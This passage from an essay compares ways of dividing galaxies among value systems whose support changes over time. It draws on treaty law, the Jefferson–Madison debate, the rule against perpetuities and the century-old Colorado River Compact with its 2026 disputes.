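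International law guards against this with strict conditions. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Even then, a state cannot use the doctrine to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. A and B would have trouble meeting these conditions, because everyone knows that moral opinion shifts and a division of galaxies is very much like a boundary.

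### The dead and the living

Eventually all ten original owners will die, and the people living under their agreement will never have signed it. Thomas Jefferson thought this made a decisive difference. He wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". *Usufruct* is the right to use something and take its fruits without ruining it for whoever comes next.

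Jefferson used this principle to calculate how long a law should last. He worked out from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, the majority that had passed a law would no longer be a majority, so he concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after 19 years. He rejected the reply that later generations could repeal what they disliked. Repeal requires people to overcome factions and badly designed institutions, whereas a law with an expiry date ends unless people renew it.

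Madison answered the following February that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so people who benefit from what a debt paid for, such as independence from Britain, can fairly be asked to help repay it. He also feared that property would lose its value as the expiry date drew near, and that people who wanted to restore the old rules would struggle against people who wanted new ones.

Madison's reply makes it hard to defend a single date on which every title ends, but it does less damage to the underlying complaint, because a trust can keep its improvements and pay its debts without controlling 60 galaxies forever. Jefferson's figure also depends on how long people live. If the ten owners lived for a million years, his reasoning would give them a very long term, although they might change their minds many times before it ended.

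Hillel Steiner objects to bequest in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) because he thinks the dead cannot hold rights. On his view, to have a right is to have the power to demand that someone perform a duty or to release them from it. A living woman who gives away a galaxy exists when the title passes, and so does the recipient. But a will takes effect only after its maker has died, so the executor would owe a duty to somebody who can neither demand its performance nor release the executor from it. Steiner regards bequest as a legal fiction, and thinks the property of the dead becomes unowned, available for others to take on fair terms.

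A's supporters could try to get around this by transferring their galaxies to trustees while they are still alive. The trustees would then owe duties to the other living members, and new members could join and make the same promises. This is a good reply for as long as each generation chooses to renew the arrangement, but the arrangement's authority then comes from the living. If the last willing member dies and the trustees stop believing in A, Steiner can again ask to whom the trustees owe anything.

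Another reply is that living people care about what will happen after they die. A father may save for decades because he wants his daughter to have his galaxies, and he will save less if the state treats them as ownerless when he dies. This justifies respecting wills to some extent, but the living may set the limits. Common-law courts long applied a rule against perpetuities, under which a gift of property generally had to take effect within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the giver made it. So a father might leave ten galaxies to his daughter outright. But if he also requires her and all her descendants to use them for A, his beliefs govern people who may have rejected them.

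### A river divided in perpetuity

Seven US states have shared the Colorado River under the same agreement for a century. Their commissioners met in Santa Fe in 1922 to divide the river between an Upper Basin, mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and a Lower Basin, mainly Arizona, California and Nevada. Norviel, McClure, Carpenter and colleagues' *Colorado River Compact* (1922) gave each basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet a year "in perpetuity" (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). It also allowed the Lower Basin to increase its use by another million acre-feet a year. The four upper states promised not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry, where the basins meet, to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten-year period.

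These amounts rested on an overestimate of the river's flow. According to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, the negotiators assumed an average of 16.4 million acre-feet a year at Lee Ferry. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026) gives much lower averages, and notes that a 1944 treaty made another 1.5 million available to Mexico. The flow has since fallen further, averaging 10.3 million over the past seven years, according to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026).

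| | Million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Flow that the negotiators assumed | 16.4 |
| Total for both basins and Mexico, with the Lower Basin's extra million | 17.5 |
| Average natural flow, 1906–2024 | 14.6 |
| Average natural flow, 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| Average natural flow over the past seven years | 10.3 |

Fixed amounts do not by themselves settle who goes without when water runs short. If 10.3 million acre-feet flow down the river and 7.5 million must pass Lee Ferry, the Upper Basin has 2.8 million left, ignoring Mexico and stored water. But the upper states promised only not to *cause* the flow to fall. If a hotter climate has reduced it, they can argue that they have kept their promise. Johnson (2026) examines what obligation the states took on at Lee Ferry, which is still unsettled after more than a hundred years.

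The upper states did better when they divided their own share in 1948. They did not know how much water would remain after they met their obligations downstream, so they used percentages. The text in the Arizona Legislature's *45-1321. Ratification* sets aside a fixed 50,000 acre-feet for the part of Arizona in the Upper Basin, then gives Colorado 51.75% of the rest, Utah 23%, Wyoming 14% and New Mexico 11.25%. If the basin has 7.5 million acre-feet to use, Colorado gets about 3.86 million. If it has only 4 million, Colorado gets about 2.04 million, and the other three states lose the same proportion.

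They also agreed in advance how to make cuts if too little water reached Lee Ferry. A state that has used more than its share over the previous ten years must first make up the excess. The states then share any remaining cut in proportion to what each used in the previous year, not counting use under rights that predate the 1922 compact. These rules cannot solve the dispute between the basins, because the percentages apply only to the water the upper states have left after meeting the fixed obligation.

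Both basins now want to avoid the loss. The existing agreements on shortages expire at the end of 2026. State leaders proposed rival plans in 2024, one from each basin, but never agreed on a joint plan. On 21 August 2026 the federal government acted without their agreement. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework when the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1963. The government will apply the framework through a series of two-year plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework allows cuts of up to 3.6 million acre-feet a year to the Lower Basin's supply and releases as low as 5 million a year from the upper reservoir, Lake Powell. Ten years of such releases would total 50 million acre-feet, two-thirds of the amount in the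 compact.

Nevada sued within days. The decision could take away up to 213,556 of the state's 300,000 acre-feet, or 71%, according to *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026). Arizona, which faces the deepest near-term cuts, joined the case in October, according to *Drawing a line in the sand* (Heath, 2026).

Voluntary schemes have made a little more progress. Bolster (2026), in *Conservation Programs in the Colorado River's Upper Basin Inch Forward*, reported in November that new water-saving programmes appeared to be on track, although the four upper states and the federal government had not agreed how to credit or store the saved water. In December the Colorado River Research Group said the wider system of negotiation had collapsed and the courts were taking over from bargaining between states.

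The comparison with the galaxies is imperfect because the states' main problem is a false belief about water, not a change of moral opinion. But values along the river have changed too. The 1922 negotiators ranked household use and farming above power generation, set no water aside for wildlife, and left the federal government's obligations to Indian tribes outside the agreement. More recently, the United States and Mexico have agreed to provide water for the river's dried-out delta. The Colorado River Research Group reports that these flows, together with about a quarter of a million planted trees, have restored 559 hectares, and that beavers and bobcats have returned. These later agreements made some room for a newer value without cancelling the old division, but 559 hectares is a very small part of the basin.

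Reopening the division itself would be far harder. The states can end the *Colorado River Compact* only by unanimous consent, and the rights it created would survive even then. Any state that prefers its present share to the likely alternative can therefore block the change.

### Four middle courses

The parties to a division of galaxies could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on something between permanent titles and shares that always change with belief. Suppose A's trust starts with 60 of the 100 galaxies, and support for A then falls from 60% to 30%.

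The parties could give each title a term. If it lasts fifty years, A's trust keeps its 60 galaxies until the term ends and then receives 30 in a new division. The trust can plan confidently for the first forty years or so, but as the end approaches it has less reason to start long projects and more reason to use up whatever it may lose, a problem that worried Madison. Staggered terms would help. If the parties re-divide 20 galaxies every decade, A goes from 60 to 54, then 48, 42, 36 and 30. No single re-division would matter enough to fight over, though the trustees would always have some titles close to expiry.

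The two-year plans on the Colorado River are at the other extreme: they let the government respond quickly but give a city little basis for deciding whether to build a new pipeline. Messages between galaxies can take millions of years, so even a fifty-year plan would be far too short there.

Alternatively, B's supporters could have the right to take galaxies if they pay for them. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called this kind of arrangement a *liability rule*, under which others may take a thing without its owner's consent if they pay a price that a court or some other outsider sets. They distinguished it from a *property rule*, under which nobody may take the thing unless its owner agrees to sell it.

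The upper states adopted a liability rule for land in 1948. If Utah needs land in Wyoming for a reservoir, it can ask Wyoming to buy the land or, if the owner will not sell, to take it by compulsory purchase. Utah then pays all the costs, and the water users compensate the local authorities for lost taxes. This power exists to help each state use its own share of the water, and it does not allow Utah to buy part of Wyoming's share against Wyoming's will.

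Full compensation would protect A's wealth but not its plans. If a galaxy is worth one unit of money, B's supporters can take 30 galaxies for 30 units. A's trust is then as rich as before, but it may have to abandon a project it had spent centuries on. B's supporters have 70 galaxies but 30 fewer units to spend on them, so the shift in belief has not changed how total wealth is divided. With half compensation, they would pay only 15 units, which would move 15 units of wealth from A to B.

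The price is the harder problem. Suppose A's supporters want to take galaxies from B and fill them with people, while B's supporters value those galaxies because they are untouched. Money is a poor substitute for the last untouched galaxy, and an outsider who considers it adequate has already taken A's side on the moral question.

The parties could instead hold some galaxies back, as the supplement to *AI 2040* suggests. If they divide only half at the start, A receives 30 and B receives 20. When support for A has fallen to 30%, they divide the other 50 into 15 and 35, for totals of 45 and 55. The first owners keep their titles, and people who have thought for longer get a say over the rest. Until then, 50 galaxies sit idle and somebody has to guard them. Waiting also favours B, so A's supporters might reasonably ask for a larger first share in return.

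The 1922 compact contained a reserve of a sort. From October 1963, once either basin was using its full amount, the states could divide any unallocated water. But they had already promised more water than the river carried in an average year. The parties to a new division would need to set aside a definite fraction at the start instead of relying on a surplus.

Finally, they could write into the contract what happens if people's beliefs change. They might agree to count their supporters every fifty years and move one galaxy for each percentage point of change since the original division, but never more than ten galaxies at a time. A's holding would then fall from 60 to 50 at the first count, 40 at the second and 30 at the third, which would give A's supporters time to finish or scale down their projects. Both sides might sign happily if each believed that the better argument would win and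 that its own was better.

Deciding whom to count is difficult. If every adult has one vote, the side with more children gains galaxies without persuading anybody. If the parties count only the original signatories and people who convert, they ignore everyone born later. Secret ballots would make intimidation less effective, but A's schools could still teach nothing except A. The contract should also refer to "each value system", not just A and B, or it will give nothing to a third view that nobody has thought of yet.

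| Arrangement | A's galaxies after support falls to 30% | Whom or what it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person owns 10 | 30 at once | Owners who change their minds | Joint projects can lose their resources |
| Permanent trust | 60 | A's project and its remaining members | The converts' galaxies serve a cause they reject |
| Fifty-year term | 60 until the term ends, then 30 | Plans that fit within the term | A rush to use things up before the end |
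| Taking with full compensation | 30, plus payment for the other 30 | A's wealth | Some losses have no fair price |
| Half held in reserve | 45 once people divide the reserve | First owners and later judgment | Long disuse, and the need for guards |
| Count every fifty years, at most 10 moved | 50, then 40, then 30 | The parties' expectations | Manipulation of the count |

These figures assume that the galaxies are still worth having when they change hands. If A's trust has used up most of its stars by the time a term ends or a count takes place, B's supporters will receive 30 depleted galaxies. The parties could follow Jefferson's idea of usufruct and forbid irreversible uses of any galaxy that might later pass to someone else, much as a tenant may plant a garden but not demolish the house. B's supporters could easily accept this rule, but it could prevent A's supporters from doing most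 of what they wanted the galaxies for.
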